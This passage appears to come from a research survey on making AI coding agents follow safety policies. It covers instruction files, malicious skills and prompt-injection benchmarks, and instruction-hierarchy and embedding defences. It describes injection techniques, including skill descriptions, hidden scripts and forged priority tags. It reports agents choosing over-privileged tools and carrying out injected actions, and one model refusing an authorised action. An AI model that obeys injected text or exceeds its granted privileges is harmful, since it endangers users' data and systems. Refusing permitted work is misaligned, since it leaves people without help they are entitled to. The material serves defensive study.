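All four models followed clearly more of a skill's steps when they had opened it, but only two respected more of its prohibitions, and only slightly more. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the tasks on which agents open a skill may differ from those on which they don't. Still, many of the prohibitions probably covered things the agents wouldn't have done anyway. Security and compliance skills, which are the most like a safety policy, were the only category in which agents did worse on prohibitions than on steps.

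### Limits that the agent has read

An agent can also exceed a skill's limits without an attacker. *FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on requests about email, online shopping and files. The skills and tools had five levels of privilege, from looking at data to bulk or administrative control, and the models could not see these levels. A broader tool could often do a narrower tool's job with less effort. For example, archiving one folder might require the folder's name, while archiving the whole mailbox requires no input.

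In the first test, the models chose one of twenty skills based on the descriptions. They failed on 35.5% to 52.7% of requests, almost always by picking a skill with more privilege than the request needed. In a second test, the models received the full text of an assigned skill, including a plain statement of its limits, and chose which tools to use. Failure rates ranged from 45.2% for Qwen 3.6-Max to 66.6% for GPT-5.4. On requests where a broader tool was more convenient, they ranged from 75.0% to 97.8%. Li, Yu and colleagues conclude that stating a limit does not enforce it.

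These rates probably overstate how often the models broke a stated limit. In the second test, any tool outside the smallest sufficient set counted as a failure, even if it was harmless. Empty or unreadable answers also counted, and they made up about a third of GPT-5.4's failures. The models named tools but never ran them. The effect of convenience is more believable, and it resembles what Okamoto and colleagues found when a purchasing agent had to choose between a rule and a cheaper vendor.

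### AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md

Project instruction files partly avoid the selection problem because the harness loads them whether or not the model selects them. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex collects these files once per run, before starting work. It takes one from the user's home directory, then at most one from each folder from the top of the repository down to the current folder. It joins them in that order, and later files override earlier ones because they appear later in the prompt. By default it stops adding files at 32 KiB, about 30,000 characters of English, so it drops the files closest to the agent's work first. A file named AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, so anyone who can add a file to the repository can displace a rule without editing it.

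These files don't rank very high. Bolin describes a message in Codex that gathers "user instructions" from several sources and has the user role, which ranks below system and developer. AGENTS.md appears to be one of those sources, so a company policy there would have the same formal rank as an employee's request. An older Codex prompt, preserved in a code change titled *prompt to read AGENTS.md files*, ranked the file even lower, below the user's direct instructions. OpenAI calls the contents "guidance", although one of its sample files includes a rule never to rotate API keys without notifying the security channel.

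Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and does not guarantee strict compliance. Claude Code delivers the text as a user message after the system prompt. It loads files in the starting folder and above at launch, but loads a file in a subfolder only once Claude reads or edits something in that subfolder. When Claude Code summarises a long conversation, it re-reads the project's main CLAUDE.md from disk, so the rules in that file survive. Rules from a subfolder's file are absent until Claude next opens a file in that subfolder.

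When files conflict, it is harder to predict which one the agent will follow. In June 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* said that project rules took priority over the user's personal rules. The current version warns that Claude may follow either.

A company can use one instruction file for several coding agents. GitHub's Copilot agent, for instance, reads AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025). But each product has its own loading rules. By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working folder or above it, and a developer's private CLAUDE.local.md counts as one. If the company's policy is in AGENTS.md, a developer who adds a CLAUDE.local.md to store formatting preferences could unknowingly switch off the policy for their own sessions.

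Developers of these products recommend other mechanisms for hard limits. In its June documentation, Anthropic recommended blocking tools, commands and file paths through settings that the harness enforces, and using CLAUDE.md for "data handling and compliance reminders". Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* makes a similar division for Codex. A rule like "never send confidential data outside the company" ends up among the reminders, however important it is, because it can't be written as a list of blocked commands.

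Project instruction files are also easier to tamper with than a system message, because an agent that can write to the repository can usually edit them. Li, Wu and colleagues warn that a malicious skill could add its own lines to these files, which would keep loading in later sessions after the user had removed the skill.

### When the skill is the attack

A skill can contain malicious instructions as easily as a safety policy. Training or prompting a model to ignore instructions in data doesn't help much here, because a skill is supposed to contain instructions. *SKILL-INJECT* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026) tested such attacks with 23 skills and 202 pairings of a legitimate task with an injected instruction. The tests used models from 2025, such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, in Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI.

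Some of the injections would be harmful in any context, such as deleting all of the user's files. Others depend on context. For example, backing up every document to an outside server is fine if the company runs the server but theft if an attacker does. Schmotz and colleagues ran the context-dependent injections with no policy, with a warning policy that forbade the action, and with a legitimising policy that authorised it. The table shows how often each of seven of the eleven models carried out the injected instruction, as a percentage of cases. The attacks were static, with one attempt each.

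| Model | No policy | Warning | Legitimising |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 64.7 | 47.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 59.7 | 25.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 30.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.4 | 24.5 | 30.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.6 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.4 | 41.0 | 58.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.6 | 56.8 | 85.6 |

The policy was in AGENTS.md for the three GPT models and in the system prompt for the other products, so the GPT rows directly measure how well a rule in a project file works against a hostile skill. The rule helped a lot, but GPT-5.2-Codex still carried out about a quarter of the forbidden actions.

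A better-written warning might have been more effective. Both policies began with the statement that some actions may seem ambiguous but are necessary, which is a strange way to introduce a prohibition. The sample warning also forbade transfers to "unapproved destinations" without naming the approved ones, so the agent had to guess whether the server in the skill was approved.

Opus 4.5 almost never carried out the action when the policy authorised it, even though doing so was correct. In one transcript, it described the genuine policy as malicious text made to look authoritative. The mistake is understandable, because a forged policy would look exactly the same. A model that rejects forged rules may also reject some real ones when both arrive as text.

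The attack worked better when the attacker also controlled one sentence of the skill's description. Across three models, the success rate rose from 26.1% to 43.7% under the warning policy and from 46.8% to 64.5% with no policy. Averaged over all three conditions, the increase was 14.1 points. (The paper's prose gives 10.6, which doesn't match the rows of its table.) Schmotz and colleagues suggest that the description makes the malicious step look like a normal part of the skill before the model considers the warning. But the attacker also made the request twice, so the experiment can't show whether repetition or placement caused the increase.

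Context-dependent injections also succeeded more often when the attacker hid the harmful part in a script (71.8%) than when the attacker used plain text (53.8%), in many cases because the agent ran the script without checking it.

Injections that are harmful in any context succeeded on a single attempt at rates from 8.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 68.3% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini. With five attempts, each placing the injection at a different point in the file, the rate for GPT-5.2 rose from 18.3% to 38.9%. These two rates come from different sets of injections, so only the direction of the change is very informative.

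### Published skills, review and signing

Many users install skills written by strangers, and the major community marketplaces don't require a security review. Li, Wu and colleagues cite an audit by Liu and colleagues that found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 42,447 published skills. They also cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 skills, about one in eight, took instructions from untrusted outside sources. Most of these skills presumably have honest authors, since a vulnerability isn't the same as an attack, but there have also been large attacks. A campaign in February 2026 compromised at least 1,184 skills in one marketplace, and another in July reached more than 1.7 million installations and stole cloud credentials and other secrets from developers' machines.

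Reviewing skills before installation would catch many injected ones. Schmotz and colleagues asked models whether they would recommend each skill. Claude Opus 4.5 recommended 97.1% of the clean skills and 4.4% of the injected ones. GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini, the weakest reviewer in their table, recommended 35.3% of the injected ones. None of the injections were tailored to fool a reviewer. Opus also rejected every injected skill when a policy authorised the action, so a company that relied on it would lose some legitimate skills.

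Review also covers only what is in the skill folder at the time. A skill can tell the agent to download code from an address whose contents the attacker changes later. The skill itself can change too, because the user's approval carries over to new versions. An attacker who takes over a trusted author's account can send malicious instructions to every existing user as a routine update.

Digital signatures would help with part of this. The author signs the files with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed them and that nobody has changed them since. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, no marketplace ties publication to a verified identity, so even this assurance is missing. A harness that refused to load anything the company's security team hadn't signed would stop lookalike skills and silent edits. The check would be out-of-band,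 since no text in a skill could make the harness skip it. It wouldn't protect against a malicious signer, a stolen key or code that a signed skill downloads later.

Signing also doesn't make a model obey the file. Once the harness verifies and loads a policy, the model receives the same tokens it would from an unsigned copy. If the policy is in the body of a skill, the agent still has to decide to open the skill.

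## Training models to rank instructions by their source

Checking who wrote a file helps only if the model then gives that author's text more weight than a stranger's. Developers try to train models to do this using an instruction hierarchy, which ranks roles. This training makes models follow rules in a system prompt considerably more reliably.

### Who assigns the labels

The ranking relies on the role labels that a chat template adds. Under the rules OpenAI published for its models in May 2024, which are preserved in DaoCloud's *Large Language Model Spec*, the application always sets the role, and the model generates only the content of its own messages. In principle, then, the model can't promote its own messages to a higher rank.

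The labels that mark a message's source differ between companies. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several formats. OpenAI's format has system, developer, user and assistant messages, plus a separate type for tool results. Anthropic's has no developer role and returns tool results as marked blocks inside user messages. A vendor's document returned by a tool therefore reaches Claude inside a user message, and the model has to learn that the tool result ranks below the rest of that message.

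### The first instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed the idea at OpenAI. They compared the models of the time to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, so that a stranger's web page had as much authority as the system message. Their ranking put system messages first, then user messages, with tool outputs at the bottom. (The analogy only goes so far. A computer's processor enforces privileges, whereas a model only learns to respect them.)

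A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it is compatible with the higher-ranked ones. For example, a chatbot that the system message sets up to sell cars should reply in Spanish if a user asks it to, but should not agree to sell a car for $1. The model should ignore an incompatible instruction if it can, and refuse if there is no other way to proceed.

Wallace and colleagues created training examples in which lower-ranked instructions were either compatible or incompatible with higher-ranked ones. For the compatible examples, they split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces, placed the pieces in messages of different ranks, and trained the model to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For the incompatible examples, they trained it to respond as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction.

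Some of these target responses came from context distillation. The researchers added a system message telling the model to treat any instructions in a text as part of the text. They collected its answers and discarded those where the injection had worked. They then trained the model on the rest without the added message, and it learned to behave as though the message were still there.

They assumed that every instruction in a web page was hostile. This avoids the problem that Kariyappa and Suh raise, in which a user wants the agent to act on requests in an email, but it also rules out a lot of useful work.

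After training, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 63% better at resisting attempts to extract its system message. Its resistance to jailbreaks improved by more than 30%, even though the training data contained no jailbreaks. It also ignored or refused harmless requests more often.

### The order at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI later added the developer role, so the order is now system, developer, user, tool. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes system messages as coming from the model provider. A company that builds an agent on OpenAI's models would normally be the developer, so its policy would rank second.

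OpenAI sets out the full ranking in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each policy in the Spec and each instruction in a conversation has an authority level. A hard safety rule outranks a user's request for help making a bomb, but a user's request for a roast outranks a default policy against abuse.

| Level | Where it comes from | What can override it |
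|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec only | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI | Root rules |
| Developer | The company building the application | Root and system rules |
| User | The user, and some defaults in the Model Spec | Any level above, and for the defaults, the user |
| Guideline | Weak defaults in the Model Spec | Almost anything, even by implication |

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, tool outputs have no authority by default. The first version, quoted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, also required the model to treat any instructions in quoted text and file attachments as information unless unquoted text explicitly directed otherwise. A user who writes "do what the emails ask" can therefore give the emails some authority, and the model has to judge how much.

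The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. According to *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the chain of command is fundamentally unchanged, but two edits matter for agents. One adds that the model should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. The other moves the principle on controlling and communicating side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this change, though it may make little practical difference given what users could already authorise.

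According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which covers the February 2025 version, explicit instructions override implicit ones at the same level, and later instructions override earlier ones. This is awkward for a company whose legal and marketing departments both write into the same prompt, as in the situations that Aithos tested. A specific order to collect customers' data could override a general duty to obey the law stated earlier, at the top of the prompt, unless a root-level rule also forbids the collection.

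Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, ranks Anthropic first, then operators (the companies that deploy Claude), then users. The constitution describes this ranking as not strict. An operator generally outranks a user, but users keep some protections that no operator can remove, and an operator who gives clearly harmful instructions loses some of the trust that comes with the role. For example, an operator can give Claude a different name and personality but can't have it deny being an AI to a user who sincerely asks.

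OpenAI can get a similar result by making such a protection a root-level rule, which keeps the order strict. The larger difference is in approach. Mowshowitz describes the Model Spec as a set of rules for action and the constitution as an attempt to shape Claude's character. A strict order is easier to test, because the labels alone usually determine which of two conflicting instructions the model should follow. With Anthropic's version, the tester also has to judge how harmful the operator's instruction is.

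### The ranking as a formula

Guo and colleagues state the strict version mathematically. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses. Number the roles from the highest rank to the lowest, and let Cᵢ be the set of responses that role i's instructions allow. Then, for each role in turn:

- if Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ is not empty, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ
- otherwise, Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

Each role can narrow the choices left by the roles above it, but it can't allow a response they have excluded. If a role's instructions would leave no permissible response, those instructions have no effect.

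In the vendor example, suppose the system message forbids sending confidential data outside the company, and a developer message requires a company signature on every email. The employee wants the agent to summarise the document and send the summary to a colleague. The document contains an instruction to email the price list to a stranger.

1. B₀ contains everything the agent could do, including emailing anything to anyone.
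2. B₁ contains only the responses that send no confidential data outside.
3. B₂ contains those in which every email also has the signature.
4. B₃ contains those in which the colleague also receives the summary.
5. C₄ contains only responses that email the price list to the stranger. The price list is confidential, so B₃ and C₄ have nothing in common, and B₄ = B₃.

The agent correctly sends the summary and ignores the hostile instruction. But if the document had asked it to delete next week's calendar entries, the formula would require the agent to delete them, because no rule forbids that and so the intersection isn't empty. The Model Spec avoids this by giving tool outputs no authority, which amounts to setting C₄ equal to B₀. Another solution is to read the employee's request as "do this and nothing else". Either way, someone still has to decide what happens when the employee does want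 the agent to follow instructions in a document.

Under the formula, a model must also follow either everything from a role or nothing from it. If the employee asks the model to send the summary to the colleague and the price list to the vendor, no response can satisfy both the whole request and the system message. A model that applied the formula literally would then ignore the whole request. In the accompanying text, Guo and colleagues have the model drop only the conflicting instructions, which is more sensible but requires dividing a message into separate instructions.

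When an agent runs, the model has to approximate these sets because no software computes them. This includes judging that a price list is confidential.

### Training on simple conflicts

IH-Challenge is a set of training tasks designed to improve that approximation. Guo and colleagues used it to train GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, and called the result GPT-5-Mini-R. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

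The researchers first had a language model write the tasks. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, a blank space for a lower-ranked message, and a short Python program that grades the response. The instructions are deliberately easy, such as including the word "kiwi", writing valid JSON (a common data format) or never revealing a PIN, so a model that fails has probably followed the wrong message. Code grades the responses because a language model judge can be fooled, and training would then reward responses that fool it. The researchers tested each grader on sample responses that should pass or fail, then reviewed the tasks by hand.

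During training, a second model without safety guardrails fills in the blank. It receives the high-ranked instruction and tries to write a message that will make the first model break it. It tests each draft on the current version of the first model and revises until it gives up or runs out of tests. The first model then answers the final message several times, and training adjusts it based on the grader's scores. The attacks get harder as training continues because they have to work against an improving model.

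A model could score well on such tasks by refusing whenever it sees a password. To discourage this, some tasks include harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system message says is not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. A model trained without these tasks was slightly more robust on average (95.7% against 94.1%), but its helpfulness score was lower (0.61 against 0.77).

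The table compares the model before and after training. Apart from unsafe behaviour, higher is better.

| Measure | GPT-5-Mini | GPT-5-Mini-R |
|---|---|---|
| Average robustness, 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to adaptive human attackers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour in safety tests | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Correct in system–user conflicts | 84% | 95% |
| Correct in developer–user conflicts | 83% | 95% |
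| Correct in system–developer conflicts | 86% | 86% |
| OpenAI's internal prompt injection test | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2 (public security test) | 88% | 91% |
| Chat win rate against OpenAI's o1 | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The human attackers were 127 paid workers who could revise their attacks as often as they liked. Those who broke a given combination of model and task type shared a bounty, usually $510. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, with an average of 33 attempts per task, and on 11.7% against the trained one, with an average of 52. This is a large improvement, but the attackers worked on the same 19 types of task as in training, so they were trying to extract a PIN or a banned word rather than make an office agent leak a file.

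The safety result is more encouraging for operators, because the training data contained no safety cases of this kind. The researchers wrote a safety policy for each category of disallowed content and put it in the system message. With the policy, the trained model was safer in every category than the original model, whether or not the original had the policy, and it stayed about as helpful. Training on the kiwi and PIN tasks therefore improved how well the model followed a written policy that no simple program could grade.

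The prompt injection results are harder to interpret. The perfect score on the internal test was against static attacks only, and the gain on the public test was just three points. When Guo and colleagues trained another model to attack GPT-5-Mini-R on the training tasks, the attacker's success rate started low and kept climbing.

It is unclear why training didn't improve how models handle conflicts between system and developer messages. This matters most to the model provider, whose rules are supposed to hold even when the instructions of the company building the application conflict with them. Training also slightly lowered scores for chat quality and user preference, although results on science and mathematics tests barely changed.

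Training also reduced the value of some simpler defences. Sandwiching (repeating the higher-ranked instruction at the end) made the original GPT-5-Mini more robust with only a slight loss of capability. With GPT-5-Mini-R, this and similar additions reduced capability more and helped less, and some reduced robustness. A second copy of the model that checked responses for violations still helped, cutting the human attackers' success rate from 11.7% to 7.1%. An operator who adopts a better-trained model should probably retest the defences built for the old one.

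### Instructions in images

Agents that use a web browser often read screenshots, and a ranking learned from text may not carry over to words in an image. Sansoterra, Zheng and Kumar (2026), in *Seeing Through Conflicts*, trained two small vision-language models on simple conflicts, such as a system message that requires three paragraphs and a user who asks for something incompatible. They presented the user's requests as text, as images, or as a mixture of both. They then tested the models on harmful user requests.

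The table gives attack success rates for the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, as percentages. In every row except the first, the system message includes a safety policy.

| Version | Request shown in image | Request split between image and text |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no policy | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| Original, with policy | 13.8 | 27.0 |
| Trained on text | 9.8 | 11.2 |
| Trained on images | 8.5 | 7.4 |
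| Trained on both | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Training on text helped, but training on both text and images worked better. But when the model also had to decode mirrored writing, training on text alone raised the attack success rate from 21.6% to 29.2%, and for the larger 8B model the policy without any training did better than every trained version. An operator whose agent reads screenshots shouldn't assume that a good score on text conflicts applies to their agent.

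### Putting the policy in the weights

Training can also teach a model the policy itself, so nobody has to put it in the prompt. The policy is then stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the agent runs.

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced in December 2024 for its reasoning models, works much like the context distillation described above. A model receives a request together with the relevant safety policy, reasons about how the policy applies, and answers. A judge model with access to the policy selects the good examples. The researchers then remove the policy from the prompts and train the model on the requests, the reasoning and the answers. In a later reinforcement learning stage, a judge model with access to the policy scores new answers. The trained model can recall the relevant parts of the policy in its reasoning when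 the prompt doesn't include them.

Training solves some of the problems of putting a rule in the prompt. A hostile document can't delete or edit the policy, a summary can't leave it out, and the agent doesn't have to open a file to find it. But an attacker can still get around the policy without erasing it. Wallace and colleagues note that jailbreaks specifically target the safety behaviour a model has learned in training. Compliance also depends on how the model interprets the situation.

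The greater limitation for operators is that the weights can't hold one company's local rules, because thousands of companies use the same model. The model can learn that confidential data deserves protection, but not that this company treats its price list as confidential, sends contracts only to three approved law firms, and last Tuesday changed which firms it approves. A large company could train its own version, but it would have to retrain whenever the rules changed and would have no simple way to confirm that the new rule had replaced the old one.

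Even the model's developer can't update the weights as quickly as a document. When OpenAI published the October 2026 Model Spec, it acknowledged that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026) reports that the company is exploring new training methods to help models internalise the Spec's principles.

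It is reasonable to train general safety rules and the ranking of roles into the weights, and to write local rules in a system or developer message. The safety tests of GPT-5-Mini-R support this division, since the training made the model respond more strongly to a policy given as text.

### More sources than roles

Four roles are too few for many agents. A coding agent might read a company-wide AGENTS.md, a project-level AGENTS.md, a skill from the security team and a skill from a stranger. A group chat might include instructions from both a manager and an intern. If all these instructions arrive under the user label, the hierarchy gives no way to rank them.

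*Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes marking each instruction with its own rank. The harness wraps each instruction in a text tag containing a number, and a sentence at the start of the prompt explains that the instruction with the lower number takes precedence. In another version, each instruction has a score and the higher score takes precedence, which makes it easy to insert a new source between two existing ones. The usual order of roles still applies first, and the numbers are used for conflicts within a role.

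Their benchmark has 853 tasks. About half are short programming problems, each with up to twelve ranks and twelve style instructions, such as whether to indent with two spaces, four spaces or tabs. The rest come from 46 real agents and have up to seven ranks. A model passes only if it follows every winning instruction and, for the programming problems, the code also works.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did best of the thirteen models, passing 42.7% of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 33.2%. These figures understate how well models rank instructions, because one mistake fails the whole task. The tasks from real agents average about thirteen winning instructions, so a model with an independent 93% chance of following each one would pass about 39% of these tasks. The ranks were also random, so a model couldn't rely on common sense about which source should matter more.

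Other results show more directly that the ranking causes difficulty. Zhang and colleagues kept the number of winning instructions fixed and added conflicting ones, going from six ranks with no conflicts to twelve ranks with up to eleven conflicts. Accuracy fell by 6.8 to 24.1 points, depending on the model. More reasoning helped a lot in some cases. GPT-5.4's pass rate on the programming tasks rose from 15.5% with no reasoning to 60.9% with high reasoning effort, where it levelled off.

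Changing how the priorities were written, without changing the order of the instructions, also affected the models' results, though it should make no difference. Switching from ranks to scores lowered accuracy on the programming tasks by 8.4 points for GPT-5.4 and 8.0 for Opus 4.6. Changing the scores slightly reversed the pass or fail result on 16.4% of tasks for GPT-5.4. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, but a company would have trouble relying on a policy that might work at priority 82 and fail at priority 84.

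None of the tasks involved an attacker. The tags are ordinary text, so a hostile document could contain a forged one. Zhang and colleagues leave that problem to future work. Role labels are somewhat harder to forge, and some designs go further by marking trusted tokens inside the model.

Both kinds of hierarchy also assume that the harness has labelled everything correctly, but He and colleagues found that all six coding-agent harnesses they tested can put untrusted text under a higher role when rebuilding the context. Better training can't solve this, because a model that follows the hierarchy perfectly will also follow a wrong label.

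## Marking trusted tokens inside the model

A role label sits at the edge of a message, so the words inside a long document carry no mark of their own. A language model first looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, a list of numbers called its embedding. The token "send" gets the same embedding in a company's system message as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer the source from the surrounding tokens.

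Several research teams have tried to give trusted and untrusted tokens different representations. Some designs mark only the borders between messages, while others mark every token, or every token at every layer of the model. An attacker might forge the mark, or the model might ignore a genuine one. Careful engineering can largely prevent forgery, but the model has to be trained to follow the mark, and training doesn't guarantee that it will.

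### Reserved delimiters

The shallowest mark is a delimiter between the instruction and the data. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) uses a program that takes the two separately and joins them with tokens reserved for this purpose. The program deletes any string in the data that would turn into a reserved token, and repeats this until none remain, because deleting one can join the text on either side into another. Commercial chat formats such as OpenAI's ChatML already had reserved tokens, so the new parts were the filter and the training.

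Delimiters don't change a token's embedding. If E is the embedding table and x is a token, the vector is E[x] wherever the token appears. In a toy model with two numbers per embedding, if "send" is (3, 1), it is (3, 1) in both the instruction and the data. Any difference in how the model represents the two has to arise in later layers, as the model relates each token to the delimiters around it.

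To teach the model what the delimiters mean, Chen and colleagues started with ordinary examples, each with an instruction, some data and a good response. They left half unchanged, and in the other half they inserted into the data an instruction from a different example, sometimes after a fake response that made the original task look finished. The target response stayed the same, so the model learned to answer the real instruction and ignore the added one.

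They tested two models, Llama-7B and Mistral-7B, on 208 tasks. The strongest handwritten attack, which imitated the delimiters, succeeded 96% of the time against both undefended models and never against the defended ones. No handwritten attack succeeded more than 2% of the time against the defended models, and the defence barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. But attacks whose wording was optimised for 500 steps, using the model's internal calculations, still succeeded on more than half of the tasks.

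### Training the model to prefer the trusted instruction

*SecAlign* (2024) kept the delimiters and the filter but changed the training. Each training example has an input x that contains an injected instruction, a good response y₊ that follows the trusted instruction, and a bad response y₋ that follows the injected one. For example, the trusted instruction might be to write a recipe, and the data might be the word "omelette" followed by an injected question about the origins of yoga. The good response is an omelette recipe, and the bad one is an essay on yoga. A program can build these examples by joining strings, without human labelling.

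The training method is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)] − β log [π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x)] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives response y to input x, and π₀ is the same probability before training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training penalises departures from the original model. The loss falls when, compared with the original model, the good response becomes more likely and the bad one less likely. StruQ, by contrast, trained the model only on good responses.

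SecAlign can make a model much less useful as an agent, although it seemed to do little harm before researchers tried it on agents. In *Meta-SecAlign*, Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3.3-70B, and the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed when there was no attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. The training examples had always placed the injected instruction at the end of the data, so the model learned to ignore the last instruction in its input, which in an agent's prompt is often the user's request. For example, when a user asked it to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent payment, it returned an empty reply.

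This is an example of a model that appears to heed a mark but has learned to rely on something else. The delimiters were present and unforged, but the model relied on position because it was an easier clue.

The team put about half of the injected instructions at the start of the data and took the example responses from the model itself instead of from an older one. Each change alone left AgentDojo utility at 15.5%, but together they raised it to 84.5%. The success rate of one static attack fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Utility was also well above the undefended model's, apparently because training removed some unrelated faults, such as repeating tool calls in a loop. Other models didn't show this gain, and Qwen3.6-27B's utility fell from 89.7% to 87.6%.

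The defended Llama could still work with text that looks like instructions. When asked to paraphrase commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly 78.9% of the time, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

### Adding a vector to every token

Delimiters put the information about privilege into a handful of tokens, and its influence may fade over the length of a long document. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Instructional Segment Embedding*, instead mark every token. The harness gives each token a number h for its source: 0 for the system, 1 for the user, 2 for data and 3 for the model's own output. The model has a second table, S, with one learned vector for each source, and the input vector becomes

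v = E[x] + S[h]

In the toy model, suppose training has produced the vector (0.5, 0) for system text and (−0.5, 1) for data. Then "send" is (3.5, 1) in a system message and (2.5, 2) in a document, so every later layer receives different numbers even if the two sentences are identical.

The harness sets h according to where the text came from and passes it to the model separately, so no text in a document can change it. A document that contains a perfect copy of a system message, including the delimiters, would still get the data vector on every token.

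Wu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-13B with four handwritten attacks that tried to make the model print a particular word. When the training examples contained no attacks, the average attack success rate was 49.4% with delimiters and 33.7% with segment embeddings. Training on attacks brought both rates below 1%. The rates rose to 17.1% with delimiters and 9.7% with segment embeddings when injections were placed at both the start and the end of the data, an arrangement that did not appear in the training examples. Segment embeddings therefore seem to help most against attacks unlike those in training.

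### Adding a vector at every layer

A mark at the input may still weaken as the vectors pass through dozens of layers, each of which mixes in information from other tokens. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, restore it each time. Their method, AIR, gives every layer j its own table Sⱼ. If vᵢⱼ is the vector for token i on its way into layer j, and kᵢ is the token's privilege level, the layer receives

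v′ᵢⱼ = vᵢⱼ + Sⱼ[kᵢ]

Suppose "send" arrives at the tenth layer as (2, 4), and that layer's table contains (0, 1) for instructions and (1, −1) for data. Adding the matching entry gives (2, 5) if the token belongs to an instruction and (3, 3) if it belongs to data. In a real model, the arriving vectors would already differ because of the earlier layers. With three privilege levels, the tables add about 400,000 parameters to Llama-3.1-8B, or 0.005% of its total.

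Kariyappa and Suh compared delimiters, segment embeddings and AIR on three models, with two kinds of training on simulated attacks. Supervised training uses only good responses, as in StruQ, while preference training uses DPO, as in SecAlign. Four static attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time against every trained version, too rarely to distinguish the methods.

A stronger attack could do so. It used full access to the model to optimise a 100-token passage placed before the injected instruction, separately for each of 208 test cases. The table gives its success rate as a percentage, estimated from the probability the model assigned to the attacker's target phrase.

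| Model and training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | AIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, supervised | 38.0 | 48.1 | 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, preference | 29.1 | 46.6 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised | 88.0 | 36.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, preference | 32.0 | 7.7 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 77.0 | 19.9 | 11.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, preference | 13.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Without defensive training, the rates were 77.5% for the smallest model and 99.5% for the other two. AIR did best in every row. The paper's abstract puts its improvement over the next best method at 1.6 to 9.2 times, but in the last row it is only 1.4 times. Segment embeddings did worse than delimiters on the smallest model, so marking more tokens isn't always better.

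The training method mattered about as much as the mark. On Llama-3.1-8B, switching from supervised to preference training cut the attack success rate with plain delimiters from 77.0% to 13.0%, nearly as low as AIR's rate with supervised training. The advantage of preference training is probably larger than the table shows, since the attack ran for 200 steps against preference-trained models and only 50 against the others.

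AIR usually had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. The main exception was Llama-3.1-8B with supervised training, which lost 4.2% on a test that compares answers with those of an older model.

The attacker's goal here was only to make the model print a word, and all the tests were single exchanges without tools. Results with this kind of attack also vary a lot between papers. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) describes SecAlign as cutting the success rate of optimised attacks to about zero, but the preference-trained models with delimiters in the table, which amount to SecAlign, had attack success rates of 13% to 32%.

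### Rotating the data tokens

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, use a fixed rotation instead of a learned vector. Instruction tokens keep their usual embedding, and data tokens have theirs turned by 90 degrees:

- for an instruction token, v = E[x]
- for a data token, v = R E[x]

The rotation R turns each pair of numbers (a, b) into (−b, a). In the toy model, "send" stays at (3, 1) in an instruction and becomes (−1, 3) in a document. The method adds no parameters, and developers can add it to an existing model, which then needs further training to process the rotated vectors correctly. As with segment embeddings, the harness marks which tokens are data. In an email assistant, it would label the user's request as an instruction and every email as data.

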